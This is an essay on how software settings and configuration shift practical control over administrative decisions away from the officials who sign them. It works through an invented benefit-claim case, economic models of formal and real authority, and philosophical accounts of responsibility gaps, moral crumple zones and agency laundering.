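# When Software Settings Decide and a Named Person Signs

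## What it means to sign a decision and what it means to control it

Large organisations make many decisions about individuals, including whether to pay a benefit, discharge a patient or grant a loan. For most of these decisions, the law or the organisation's rules require a particular person, such as a caseworker, doctor or manager, to approve the result. That person, the signing official, holds formal responsibility, which means that their approval makes the decision official and they must answer for it.

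Practical control is the power to change what the organisation decides, in one case or across many. A village doctor who examines a patient, picks a treatment and signs the prescription has both practical control and formal responsibility. A person who signs a file after somebody else has settled most of the answer still has formal responsibility, but less practical control.

Software makes this easy, because someone has to choose in advance which facts go into the form, how much each one counts, and what happens if nobody acts on the case. These choices make up the system's configuration, meaning every setting that someone can change without changing the law or the official's mandate. Whoever makes the choices is the configuring body, which may be an agency's headquarters, a hospital's management or a software supplier. The system doesn't need artificial intelligence and can be as simple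 as a points table in a spreadsheet.

### One benefit claim, from the settings to the appeal

An invented case shows where the power to decide lies. A statute grants an allowance to people whose illness "substantially limits" their ability to work and gives the decision on each claim to a caseworker. Ms Vega, a warehouse worker with a bad back, applies, and Mr Holm is her caseworker.

Headquarters starts to shape her result months before she applies. The legislature left "substantially limits" vague, so headquarters had to turn the phrase into something a computer could process. It bought a tool that adds up points: 20 for a claimant under fifty, 25 for anyone who has worked in the past two years, and 17 for a type of illness from which most people recover. Headquarters treats the total as a prediction, the percentage chance that the claimant will be back at work within a year. At this stage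 headquarters can change the result for every claimant at once, and so can the supplier if headquarters accepts the standard settings, but Ms Vega and Mr Holm cannot change anything.

Then she fills in the form. Her answers affect her result, as do any corrections by a clerk. But her only work in the past two years was a trial week that she had to cut short because of the pain, and the form has no field for that. She ticks "yes" under recent work, and her score is 62.

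Even if a score of 62 predicted a claimant's prospects perfectly, it would not settle whether that person should get the allowance. Headquarters turns the prediction into a recommendation by using a threshold, which it has set at 60. Claimants who score 60 or above get a recommendation to refuse, and those who score below 60 get a recommendation to grant. Whoever sets the threshold can change the outcome for Ms Vega and everyone else whose score is near it.

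Mr Holm opens the file, one of forty that day. The "refuse" box is already ticked, so refusal is the default and takes effect unless someone changes it. To override the recommendation, he must write out his reasons and get a supervisor's countersignature. He still has the legal power to give Ms Vega her allowance, but in practice that depends on whether he has time to telephone her and hear about the trial week, and on whether the supervisor signs. He would have to repeat the whole process for the next claimant with the same problem.

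Ms Vega appeals to the tribunal, which can reverse the refusal. If it finds that the agency has misread the statute, it may also force headquarters to change the settings for everyone. But the tribunal hears only from people who appeal, and it sees only the file, which contains a form, a score, and a standard paragraph of reasons above Mr Holm's name.

Headquarters could have changed her prospects in any of the following ways without changing the statute or the name at the bottom of the letter.

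| Setting | Old value | New value | Effect on Ms Vega's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 60 | 65 | Her 62 now brings a recommendation to grant |
| Points for recent work | 25 | 20 | Her score falls to 57, and the recommendation is to grant |
| Default | "Refuse" already ticked | No box ticked | Mr Holm has to choose |
| Options on screen | Accept or override | Also "send for medical examination" | He can find out more without an override |
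| Required fields | None on failed attempts to work | "Did illness end this job?" | The trial week enters the file |

Real agencies use similar tools. The US Social Security Administration requires its disability examiners to use eCAT, a program that takes them through a five-step legal test with screens and required fields, then generates the official explanation of the decision. Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, describes an update that stopped examiners from inadvertently using one rule to direct a determination. The agency changed the software but not the regulation. This example does not establish Talbert's claim that design choices shape outcomes, because he gives no count of decisions that came out differently, and the update may simply have prevented mistakes. His other example, a US immigration detention tool that lost its option to recommend release,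 is a much better test.

### Advice, nominal review and full automation

If Mr Holm has an hour for each file, a doctor's letter to consult and a supervisor who readily approves overrides, the software's recommendation is only advice. He could agree with it 95 times in 100 and still be making the decisions, provided he would catch the five recommendations that were wrong. A high rate of agreement therefore doesn't prove that the person has no control.

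Suppose instead that he has two minutes, cannot see the doctor's letter, and has a supervisor who rejects every override. He still signs and the agency still records his approval, but the review is nominal because his approval could not have changed the outcome. In *Liable, but Not in Control?*, Wagner (2019) calls much the same thing "quasi-automation", meaning an otherwise fully automated system that includes humans as a rubber stamp. One of his cases is border police who receive computer-generated leads on airline passengers. The officers are "free to do whatever they want in theory", but Wagner thinks they will end up following the leads. He also cites an EU border agency figure that guards have an average of 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate, but that figure describes ordinary passport checks. His view that officers follow the leads is plausible, but it rests partly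 on conversations with people who know the field, and nobody measured whether officers do so.

Under full automation, no person handles the individual case. Dutch child benefit mostly works this way. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that in 2014 the computer system settled 77% of applications. Civil servants handled the rest, either because the system had flagged possible fraud or because the claim had a foreign element and the database lacked the information. So the settings also determined which cases went to a person.

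To an outsider, nominal review looks exactly like advice. *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) distinguishes whether a human is in the loop from whether a human appears to be, two questions that people usually treat as one. "Human in the loop" commonly refers to any arrangement in which a person must approve a system's output or can stop it, but Brennan-Marquez and colleagues also require that the person have some meaningful influence over particular cases. By that standard, the two-minute Mr Holm only appears to be in the loop.

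The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for EU institutions, looks at the reviewer's reasons instead. According to its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a decision becomes equivalent to an automated one when the operator accepts the output mainly because a machine produced it. This is automation bias, the tendency to follow a system even when other available information contradicts it. It differs from nominal review because an official who has time, information and authority but always defers to the screen has practical control and doesn't use it. Training might help that official, but it wouldn't help one with two minutes and no doctor's letter. The EDPS also describes a case in between, where the operator is allowed to override the system but doesn't dare to, for fear of the consequences if the recommendation later proves right.

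One can distinguish real review from nominal review by asking, as Wagner et al. (2025) do, which options the reviewers have, what data they see, how much time they get, and what accountability and liability attach to their decisions. Headquarters, which configures the system, decides the first three for Mr Holm's office, so it also determines how far his signature reflects real review.

### From the street to the screen to the system

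The older worry was that officials who deal directly with the public had too much control. Lipsky (1980), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, argued that teachers, police officers and welfare workers make public policy, because they have wide discretion over individuals and their decisions add up to what the agency does. He recognized that legislators and senior administrators limited this discretion by setting benefit levels, eligibility categories and rules, but the rules left gaps that staff were good at finding.

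In December 1968, under federal pressure to integrate its housing projects racially, the Boston Housing Authority adopted a "1-2-3 rule". Staff could offer an applicant places only in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates, and anyone who refused those offers went to the bottom of the waiting list. The rule was meant to remove personal discretion, but staff found ways around it. They told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies. Files went missing, and employees chose which ones to find. Managers of individual projects failed to report vacancies. The applicants who gained were elderly poor whites, whom the authority had traditionally favoured, so staff discretion was no guarantee of fairness.

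Lipsky also wrote that society was not prepared to abandon decisions about people to machines, but officials in one Dutch office were already close to doing so. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces the history of the department that awarded student grants. Its officials originally knew many applicants personally and judged each one as they saw fit; they once gave a girl less money than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The department began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print letters. Each step that it automated forced it to standardise the step before. By the early 1980s the officials in practice "merely pressed a button" and could do little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed, though they remained formally responsible for assessing applications.

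Bovens and Zouridis call this kind of organisation a screen-level bureaucracy. After a new law in 1986, the staff mostly typed in students' forms, and a person assessed an application only if the student objected to the result. From about 1996, students increasingly entered their own data, and the staff moved on to building systems and linking them to other agencies' systems. Bovens and Zouridis call this a system-level bureaucracy, in which nobody handles routine cases.

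The discretion remained, because somebody had to decide how to define terms that the law left vague and how to turn them into a decision tree. In the student grant system, for instance, the designers built in their own interpretation of the rules on travel expenses, and an administrative court rejected it. Bovens and Zouridis conclude that system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts are the new equivalents of Lipsky's officials. They call the change "insidious". Politicians approved the investments and the amendments to the rules, but never explicitly debated whether they wanted the result.

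Bovens and Zouridis draw on two Dutch case studies, on student grants and traffic fines, and limit their claim to agencies that process thousands of similar cases under detailed law. They also acknowledge that automation brings real gains. The head of the old grants department once saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. Software would not base a decision on such a chance observation. A footnote in the article cites research on expert systems in Dutch agencies, which found that the legal quality of decisions rose sharply with full computer support, and that most errors occurred where the support was incomplete and civil servants relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis suggest that the screen-level arrangement, in which a person signs what the computer proposes, may therefore be the worst of the three.

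In later research, Zouridis and colleagues cite studies in which frontline staff kept some discretion but hid it, for example by choosing how to enter the facts. They also observe that the formal structure of authority has not changed. At the Dutch agency that collects traffic fines, a small team of developers shapes much of the software but has no formal power to decide anything. Ministers and top managers still sign off on the changes.

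### What software adds to rules and forms

Rules, forms and countersignatures constrained officials long before software did, and AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) points out that rubber-stamping is also older than automated decision-making. Software has changed how tightly the constraints bind, how fast they can be altered and how well outsiders can see them.

A paper rule needs people to carry it out, and they may bend it, as they did in Boston. Dutch law even requires an official applying a written policy rule to ask in each case whether to apply it. When the software has no button for an option, the official has no such choice. Talbert describes the constraint in eCAT as fixed before any case opens, the same in every case, and impossible for the examiner to adjust. Headquarters can also change a software setting overnight. To change how five hundred caseworkers read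 a circular, it has to write to them, train them and check their work, whereas a new threshold applies to the next claim.

This control is hard to see. If eCAT does not offer a line of reasoning, that reasoning never appears in the explanation that judges read, and nothing in the file shows that it is missing. Zouridis and colleagues found that in the Dutch child benefit and income tax systems, even IT experts could not isolate the decision rules from the rest of the software.

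Newer AI fits the same pattern. Under a plan in Nevada that AUSPUBLAW discusses, a referee reviews a document drafted by generative AI and revises it if they disagree with it. The state agency then investigates the discrepancy. The investigation may well improve the system, but it also makes disagreeing more trouble than agreeing. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, considers future AI agents that set their own intermediate objectives. Even the body that configures such an agent may not have chosen every setting that matters.

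Still, being able to change a setting does not prove that the change affects decisions. Mr Holm might notice that the threshold had moved and keep deciding as he did before, since the law still gives him the decision. Or he might sign whatever reaches him. Do decisions change when the settings change but the official's mandate does not, and who is accountable for them?

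## Models of authority: how the power to approve can lose its effect

In the invented benefits office, Mr Holm keeps the right to grant Ms Vega's allowance, but headquarters largely determines the answer. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, gave economists their standard model of how this can happen. They call the right to decide "formal authority" and practical control "real authority". For example, shareholders formally control a company's board, but top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp whatever the divisions propose. The people at the top sign because the people below them know more, and nobody needs to break a rule or deceive anyone.

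### Who decides when only one side knows the facts

The model has a principal, who holds the right to decide, and an agent, who works for her. They can carry out one project from a list, or none. At first, all the projects look the same to both, and the list includes at least one disaster for each of them, so neither wants to choose blindly. Both put effort into finding out what each project would bring. The principal succeeds with probability E and the agent with probability e.

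If the principal succeeds, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the agent proposes. If only the agent succeeds, he proposes his own favourite, and she accepts it if their interests are close enough that she expects it to be better for her than doing nothing. If both fail, they do nothing.

The agent therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E)e. When E is 0.1 and e is 0.9, that probability is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The principal makes her own choice 10% of the time, and in the remaining 9% there is no project. She could veto any of the agent's proposals, but since she can't tell good ones from bad, doing so would leave her worse off.

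She could also examine the projects more closely herself, though the better her agent is, the less she gains. Suppose he knows the facts 90% of the time, and his favourite project is worth, on average, 80% as much to her as her own favourite. If she approves everything without looking, she gets 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, of the best possible result. Raising her own chance of being informed by ten percentage points adds only 2.8 points to that, without accounting for the time she spends. If the agent knew the facts half the time, and his favourite was worth half as much to her as her own, the same increase would add 7.5 points.

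A principal with a good agent thus has good reason to check very little, and Aghion and Tirole show that heavy workloads and urgent deadlines make her check even less. They even argue that the best-run firm always overloads its managers, because an overloaded boss can't interfere much and subordinates work harder on proposals they expect to be accepted.

### Mr Holm in the principal's place

In the benefits office, Mr Holm corresponds to the principal, and the scoring tool and headquarters to the agent. His E is low because he has forty files to get through, and e is high if the tool predicts well. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the same theory to AI decision support in companies. The paper argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep the formal sign-off. This is a deduction from the theory, so it holds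 only as far as the theory fits.

The model differs from Mr Holm's situation in several ways. In the model, the principal is the boss, who hires the agent and decides for herself how hard to check. Mr Holm didn't choose the tool, and his employer, headquarters, is on the agent's side of the model and sets his caseload. Headquarters can lower his E by sending him more files. The tool has no interests that could agree or conflict with his, so the relevant interests are those of headquarters and the supplier, which may want what the statute requires of him or something else, such as lower spending.

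In the model, an agent who has learned nothing admits it and recommends doing nothing. Headquarters' tool instead prints a score for every claimant, with a box already ticked, even when the form had no room for the fact that mattered. Mr Holm therefore also signs the 9% of cases in which neither side knows the facts, and the tool's answer stands in 90% of cases instead of 81%.

The argument for overloading managers doesn't carry over either, because a points table won't try harder if Mr Holm leaves it alone.

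Aghion and Tirole add in a footnote that complete rubber-stamping depends on their assumptions about what the projects are worth. If some of the agent's possible projects would harm the principal, she can refuse to approve anything until he shows her evidence that rules those out. Mr Holm could similarly decline to sign any refusal based on recent work until the file showed that the work wasn't a failed attempt, but only headquarters can add a field for that to the form.

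### The price of disagreeing

In the basic model, the principal can overrule the agent freely, whereas Mr Holm must give written reasons and get a countersignature. Aghion and Tirole also consider a variant in which the agent starts work without approval and the principal must pay to stop him. She then intervenes only when the stakes exceed the cost, and lets smaller mistakes stand.

A simple rule, offered as an illustration and not as a finding, adds the fear of blame. An official overrules a recommendation when

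pB > (1 − p)L + f

Here p is the probability the official assigns to the recommendation being wrong, B is the gain from correcting it, L is the blame if overruling proves to be a mistake, and f is the effort that overruling takes. Rearranging the terms shows that p must exceed (L + f) / (B + L) for the official to overrule.

| Office | B | L | f | How sure the official must be that the recommendation is wrong |
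|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little blame, no paperwork | 1 | 1 | 0 | Over 50% |
| Little blame, some paperwork | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Over 75% |
| Heavy blame, no paperwork | 1 | 4 | 0 | Over 80% |
| Heavy blame, some paperwork | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | Over 90% |

In the last of these offices, an official who is 85% sure that a refusal is wrong will sign it anyway.

If the tool has a good record, it takes stronger evidence than one might expect to conclude that it has erred in a particular case. Suppose Mr Holm knows that it errs in one claim out of ten, and he telephones Ms Vega. To make him 50% sure of an error, what she tells him must be nine times as likely if the recommendation is wrong as if it is right. To make him 90% sure, it must be 81 times as likely. Her account of the trial week might well meet the first threshold but is unlikely to meet the second. The economist Alex Albright uses a related idea,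 judges' liability for their mistakes, to model how judges respond to a tool.

The rule assumes that nobody blames an official for following a bad recommendation. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) describes a similar imbalance. Someone who wrongly overrides an AI system bears full responsibility for ignoring it, while someone who follows it into an error can often plead that the system was reliable or too opaque to question. Niu argues that this imbalance exists but doesn't measure it, and one of the paper's own examples is evidence against it. A US lawyer who filed a brief containing precedents made up by ChatGPT received the full professional sanction. If officials expected as much blame for wrongly following as for wrongly overruling, a value of 4 in each case, the bar in the strictest office would drop from 90% to 50%.

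Niu's main example of the effort term comes from Ming dynasty China. In 1380 the Hongwu Emperor abolished the post of prime minister to hold all executive power himself, but found that one man couldn't handle all the reports from the provinces. A Grand Secretariat developed to read them, and its secretaries attached a draft reply to each. Only the emperor could make a reply official, using a vermilion brush. He could approve a draft with a stroke of the brush, but to reject one he had to think the matter through from the beginning and write a new reply. According to the dynasty's official history, as Niu quotes it, "whatever the Cabinet proposes, the Emperor approves".

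The same paper describes an earlier case under the Tang, when eunuchs who began as messengers came to decide which reports the emperor saw first. If a report of famine reached him only after he had approved a military campaign, he had made that decision without taking the famine into account.

These stories illustrate the effort of disagreeing and the lack of information, but they leave out blame. An emperor didn't need a supervisor to countersign his rejections, and he didn't answer to a tribunal. He could also dismiss a secretary, whereas Mr Holm can't dismiss headquarters. And a historian's remark isn't enough to establish how many drafts emperors changed.

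Niu adds a statistical test, but it concerns whether failures become public, not who controls decisions. Niu finds that in ten advanced democracies from 2016 to 2024, a public database became less likely to list any AI incident in a country as its government put more of its services online. The result is fragile because the main estimate, from 80 observations, misses the usual 5% significance level, and the version that reaches it uses only six countries. Niu concedes that the data can't rule out the simpler explanation that governments with better systems have fewer failures.

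### What a settings change does to a thousand decisions

Small pressures on each official can add up to a large effect when somebody changes the settings. Suppose a detention agency's tool makes 1,000 recommendations, and changing its settings flips 200 of them from "release" to "detain". If officials follow the tool 95% of the time both before and after the change, they would have detained 10 of those 200 people under the old settings, against the tool's advice, and would detain 190 under the new ones.

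So 180 more people go into detention under the same law, with the same officials signing. A manager who watches only the override rate will see nothing unusual, because the officials overrule the tool in 50 of the 1,000 cases both times.

In a second hypothetical agency, the officials also agree with the tool 95% of the time, but they do so because they judge each case themselves and the tool is usually right. When the settings change, they still release 190 of the 200, and their agreement with the tool across all 1,000 cases falls from 95% to 77%. The two agencies had identical records before the change, so no one could tell from those records which officials were deciding until the settings changed.

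Even this comparison can mislead. If the agency changed the settings because it had learned something new about the risk, officials who trusted the tool and detained more people might have been acting sensibly. The 95% figure is also an assumption, and only records from real offices can replace it with a measurement.

### When the official has the upper hand

Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, worry about the opposite problem. In their model, a strategic decision-maker chooses an algorithm to serve a social goal, and a practical decision-maker makes the final decision about each person. In their example, an employment service uses an algorithm to recommend which jobseekers should get training, and a caseworker accepts or changes the recommendation. If caseworkers can do whatever they like, the strategic decision-maker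 has no control over the outcome. The Boston housing staff who found ways around the 1-2-3 rule came close to this.

The strategist can choose the wrong algorithm even if caseworkers may change only a small share of the recommendations. To illustrate the proof with numbers, suppose one algorithm is right 85% of the time and another 83%. A strategist who doesn't account for the caseworkers picks the first. But if caseworkers may change 5% of recommendations, and can spot the second algorithm's mistakes but not the first's, the second is the better choice because they can raise its accuracy to 88%.

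Tschiatschek and colleagues also ran an experiment without real officials. They trained an algorithm on 506 records from an old data set on Boston house prices to sort them into above and below the median. Two weights represented the strategist's values by penalising the algorithm for decisions that depended on an area's share of Black residents or its property tax rate. A wide range of other weights produced decisions that differed from the strategist's in no more than 1% of cases, or about five records. They conclude that an official who changes a handful of decisions can blur the values the strategist meant to pursue.

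Another explanation for the same result is that the weights made little difference to the decisions. In a further test on new data, the decisions were right between 45% and 55% of the time, depending on who optimised what. Guessing would be about as accurate, so the experiment is weak evidence of what happens in an employment office.

This model and the one from 1997 lead to opposite conclusions largely because they rest on different assumptions about the official. Here the caseworker can disagree without effort or blame, though the number of changes may be capped. With L and f both at zero in the override rule, the slightest doubt is enough reason to overrule. Tschiatschek and colleagues recommend that organisations carefully review the reasons of officials who often depart from the algorithm. That might catch prejudiced caseworkers, but it would also increase the effort and expected blame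 of disagreeing for everyone else, and so return control to whoever chose the algorithm.

### Counting the points where a person's answer matters

In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) first consider whether a person's answer can change the output at all. They borrow the oracle machine from the theory of computation. This is a program that pauses at certain steps, passes a question to an outside source (in their version, a person) and continues with the answer. A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different final outputs, and the power to halt the program doesn't count.

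On this basis they define three arrangements:

- **Trivial monitoring** has no real queries. A driver gets one route from a route planner and can only take it or leave it.
- **Endpoint action** has exactly one, and the answer becomes the output. The planner offers the fastest route and the most fuel-efficient one, and the driver picks.
- **Involved interaction** has more than one, possibly with no limit set in advance. The driver says that she wants to visit her brother, answers questions about dates and luggage, and may end up with advice to take the train.

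Mr Holm can accept or override the refusal on his screen, but if his supervisor rejects every override, the refusal goes out whatever he answers. The screen then only looks like endpoint action, because no real query remains. A precise test for nominal review is therefore whether the reviewer's answer can change the outcome.

The test covers what could happen, not what is likely to. As long as the supervisor occasionally signs, Mr Holm faces one real query whether he has two minutes or an hour. The 2019 fire at Notre-Dame in Paris, which Chiodo and colleagues discuss, shows how much this leaves out. They class the cathedral's alarm system as endpoint action because it left calling the fire brigade to people. The employee on duty was on his third day. The alarm message didn't specify where the fire was, and the guard who went to look climbed to the attic of the wrong building. Over 30 minutes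 passed between the first detection and the call.

They therefore pair the formal types with a list of ways oversight fails, including too little time, too little training and a lack of courage. They also observe that twenty yes-or-no questions in a row are formally equivalent to a single menu of 2²⁰ (more than a million) options, which nobody could use.

A real system's type is hard to determine because a program can prompt a person for a judgement and then not use the reply.

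Chiodo and colleagues favour more human involvement but argue that it brings an "unavoidable trade-off". The more often person and machine respond to each other, the more influence the person has, and the harder it is to work out afterwards which of them caused a bad result. "Unavoidable" seems too strong. The program in their formal model is deterministic, so an investigator with a full record of the person's answers could rerun the case and change one answer at a time. Their claim is more convincing for a chatbot whose replies vary from run to run. It is also somewhat convincing for any long exchange, because a rerun can't show how the person would have answered a different question.

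### The missing measurements

The conclusions depend on how large E, L and f are in a real office, which none of these models can establish. Aghion and Tirole admit that real authority is hard to measure. They suggest using questionnaires, checking whom decisions benefit and whom people in the organisation try to win over, and counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates. They warn that the count can mislead, because an agent who expects to be overruled won't make the proposal. The override rate in Mr Holm's agency could mislead in the same way. If headquarters had learned which recommendations caseworkers would reject and adjusted the tool to avoid them, the rate would be low because the caseworkers had influence.

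Court rulings are another indirect source. Aghion and Tirole describe a view, gaining support among legal specialists in the 1990s, that directors should bear more liability when they have fewer activities to oversee. By that reasoning, Mr Holm's liability should shrink each time headquarters adds to his caseload.

An agency could estimate E by planting errors in files and seeing how many its officials catch. It could get some idea of f by comparing how long an override and an acceptance take. Blame is harder to measure, because officials act on the blame they expect, and a disciplinary record contains only what happened to the few who took the risk. The three problems also need different remedies. Scrapping the countersignature would help an official who knows that a refusal is wrong, but not one who has never heard about the trial week.

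## Who is responsible when control has moved: the philosophical arguments

Suppose Ms Vega wins her appeal. The tribunal accepts that the trial week was a failed attempt to work, and she gets her allowance eleven months late, after losing her flat. When a journalist asks who was responsible for the refusal, the agency replies that a trained caseworker reviewed the claim and signed the decision.

The reply is true, but it seems unfair to Mr Holm. The argument behind that reaction has five steps:

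1. It is fair to blame people for a decision only if they had enough control over it and knew, or could reasonably have found out, the facts that mattered.
2. Mr Holm lacked the control, the knowledge or both.
3. So it is unfair to blame him, or at least to blame him alone.
4. Headquarters and the supplier had more control and could have found out more, but the agency's reply leaves them out.
5. So the people who did most to bring about the refusal escape having to answer for it.

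### Control and knowledge as conditions of blame

Matthias (2004) holds in *The responsibility gap* that people are responsible for an action only if they know the particular facts surrounding it and can freely choose among suitable alternatives. His example is a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody would hold the technician responsible.

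Control at the last moment is too narrow a test of responsibility. *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2019) retells the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's story of a captain who gets drunk and wrecks his ship. He may be unable to steer by the time he hits the rocks, but he is still to blame if he chose to drink. The same reasoning applies to headquarters. Its staff never handled Ms Vega's file, but months earlier they approved a form with no field for failed attempts to work. When judging responsibility, Rubel and colleagues also consider what a party could have learned under reasonable conditions, since otherwise anyone could avoid blame by staying ignorant.

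Dan Davies proposes a stricter rule in *The Unaccountability Machine*, quoted in Working Library's *Accountability sinks*: people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it. This is wrong as a description of offices, because Mr Holm answers for more than he can change and the supplier answers for less than it can. The rule works better as a standard of fairness, but it leaves out knowledge. Someone who could easily have changed a decision, but had no way to tell it was mistaken, doesn't deserve blame for it.

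Somebody may owe Ms Vega an explanation even if nobody deserves blame. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) defend "strict moral answerability" in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. On this view, a person who sets an AI agent to work must answer for what it does even if she was not at fault, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. In the benefits office, headquarters had most of the opportunity to do so.

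### What Mr Holm could have done

Whether Mr Holm lacked control depends on what people are blaming him for. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) treats responsibility as a relation between an actor and a particular occurrence. Mr Holm could have changed the refusal of Ms Vega's claim, though doing so would have had some downside for him. He had no power over the refusals that other caseworkers signed because the same field was missing.

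Whether the signing official is to blame also depends on the working conditions in his office. If he had an hour for each file and a cooperative supervisor, he had both control and access to the facts, so the second step of the argument is false and blaming him is fair. If he had two minutes and no doctor's letter, he couldn't have learned what he needed. The argument therefore can't excuse all signing officials.

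Saying that his signature caused the refusal doesn't help either. Porter and colleagues suggest counting something as a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. If the letter can't go out unsigned, his signature passes that test, but so do the 25 points for recent work and the threshold of 60, and the test doesn't rank the three.

One objection is that Mr Holm accepted a job that consists of answering for decisions. According to Matthias, acceptance normally counts because an operator can learn from the manual what a machine will do, and by switching it on she takes responsibility for the consequences. But if headquarters moves the threshold overnight without telling Mr Holm, he no longer has an accurate manual.

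Porter and colleagues add that a role should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and compatible with the person's other duties. They consider it unrealistic to expect a human to take over an autonomous vehicle instantly. Mr Holm's role is not achievable at forty files a day, and his duty to consider each claim conflicts with his duty to finish them all. But he accepted the job and knows he can't do it as described, so he deserves some blame if he never tells anyone.

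Mr Holm wouldn't have helped Ms Vega by withholding his signature, because in his office the refusal takes effect unless someone changes it. In an office where nothing goes out unsigned, the file would probably pass to a colleague. That doesn't fully excuse signing, because an official who is 85% sure that a refusal is wrong does wrong by signing it, even if a colleague would have signed it too. But this objection applies only to officials who have some reason to doubt the decision, and nothing in the file gave Mr Holm one.

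One might object that he had no reason to doubt it only because he chose not to look. If he had an hour for each file, this objection succeeds, and his ignorance resembles the captain's drunkenness. If he had forty files, he might have had time to telephone three claimants, but he would not have known which three to choose. Walton (2026) points out in *The Decision No One Authored* that a good track record makes it reasonable to check a system less, so people stop checking just before the rare case in which it would have mattered.

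A warning would change this. If the tribunal had already reversed two of Mr Holm's refusals because of failed trial weeks, he should have watched for a third. Headquarters has less excuse than he does, because it can collect the tribunal's rulings on every caseworker's decisions.

So blaming Mr Holm alone is unfair in most versions of the office, though he may deserve part of the blame. Headquarters doesn't necessarily escape blame when people blame him, because blame isn't a fixed sum and people can blame both. The last step of the argument is a factual claim about whom people pursue when something goes wrong. Experiments on blame and inquiries such as the one into the British Post Office can help test it.

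### Four versions of the same refusal

Four terms for misplaced or missing responsibility are easy to confuse. Changing a few facts about the benefits office separates them.

| Term | Mr Holm | Headquarters | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility gap | Could not have foreseen the error | Could not have foreseen it either | Nobody qualifies for blame |
| Moral crumple zone | Had little control, but gets the blame | Had control | The wrong person takes the blame |
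| Agency laundering | May have had control or not | Shaped the outcome, then points to the tool | A responsible party hides its own part |
| Answerability gap | Was free to override | Bought the terms of the decision ready-made | Nobody judged those terms |

**Responsibility gap.** Matthias was writing about learning machines, such as a lift system that keeps adjusting to a building's traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the system had changed its own parameters while in use. Headquarters' points table doesn't create such a gap, since anyone there can read it and correct it. To create one, headquarters would have to replace the table with a program that rewrites its own weights every night. The program might then begin to treat a week's work as strong evidence of recovery, which nobody could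 have foreseen.

Even then, headquarters chose to use a program that behaves unpredictably. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without proper warnings, though he considers this a separate point. It seems to be the main point for Ms Vega, who has more reason to ask why the agency used such a program than why the program changed a weight on a particular night. Other philosophers doubt that the gap exists. Walton reports that Tigard thinks the ordinary ways people hold one another responsible can adapt to new technology, and that Königs thinks nobody has specified clearly enough when a gap would arise.

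Matthias considers having a human expert verify each result and take responsibility for it. He rejects this simple remedy for his example of a cancer-detection system because the system is meant for places that have no such expert. The benefits office has a caseworker on every file, but adding a person creates other problems.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines several high-profile accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage of them. Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people misattribute responsibility to someone who had limited control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the driver. According to EPIC's summary of her work, a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator, and may do so "accidentally or intentionally".

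The agency would make Mr Holm a crumple zone if it gave him two minutes per file, rejected all his overrides, and then disciplined him for not telephoning Ms Vega. This version has no responsibility gap, because headquarters could have foreseen the error and prevented it. The accidents Elish describes show that this pattern can occur, but a handful of famous cases can't show how common it is.

**Agency laundering.** For Rubel and colleagues, a party launders its agency if it meets all of these conditions:

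1. It is morally responsible for some area of decisions.
2. It ensures that something else, such as a tool, a process or another person, is part of the cause of what happens there.
3. It credits that other thing, openly or by implication, with qualities such as neutrality or reliability.
4. It thereby obscures how much it caused itself.
5. As a result, it fails to account properly for events for which it is responsible.

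Suppose headquarters wants to cut spending, calculates that a threshold of 60 will do it, and tells the journalist that an objective tool assessed Ms Vega's claim. This is laundering even if nobody blames Mr Holm. If the agency also disciplines him, he becomes a crumple zone.

Delegation alone isn't agency laundering. Rubel and colleagues imagine a department chair who wants to abolish a subject and appoints a committee that she knows will vote to do so. When her colleagues complain, she says the committee decided. Another chair expects the same vote but appoints the committee because she believes in democratic government. Only the first chair launders her agency, because the second has told her colleagues everything she needs to account for.

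Steering people through software isn't laundering either, if the company is open about what it is doing. Rubel and colleagues say Uber isn't laundering when it reminds drivers of their earnings goals, a practice it has acknowledged. They say it is laundering in the case of surge pricing. Uber urged drivers to work when it expected higher fares, and the extra drivers made those fares less likely. Yet its chief executive said that "the market is setting the price".

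The definition also covers laundering that nobody planned in advance. In 2017 journalists discovered that Facebook's automated system let advertisers target a category called "Jew hater", and Rubel and colleagues classify Facebook's response as laundering whether the company had known about such problems or was merely negligent. An agency could therefore end up with bad settings by accident and launder its responsibility later, through what it tells the press. It could even do so by claiming a responsibility gap. Rubel and colleagues give the example of a toymaker that says nobody could have foreseen that its learning robot would injure a child, because the robot was too opaque.

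**Answerability gap.** Walton imagines a firm that uses software to rank job applicants by how likely they are to become a "high performer". The recruiter can always override the ranking, and the firm can name her as the person who decided. But nobody considered whether the software's definition of a high performer was the right standard for this job.

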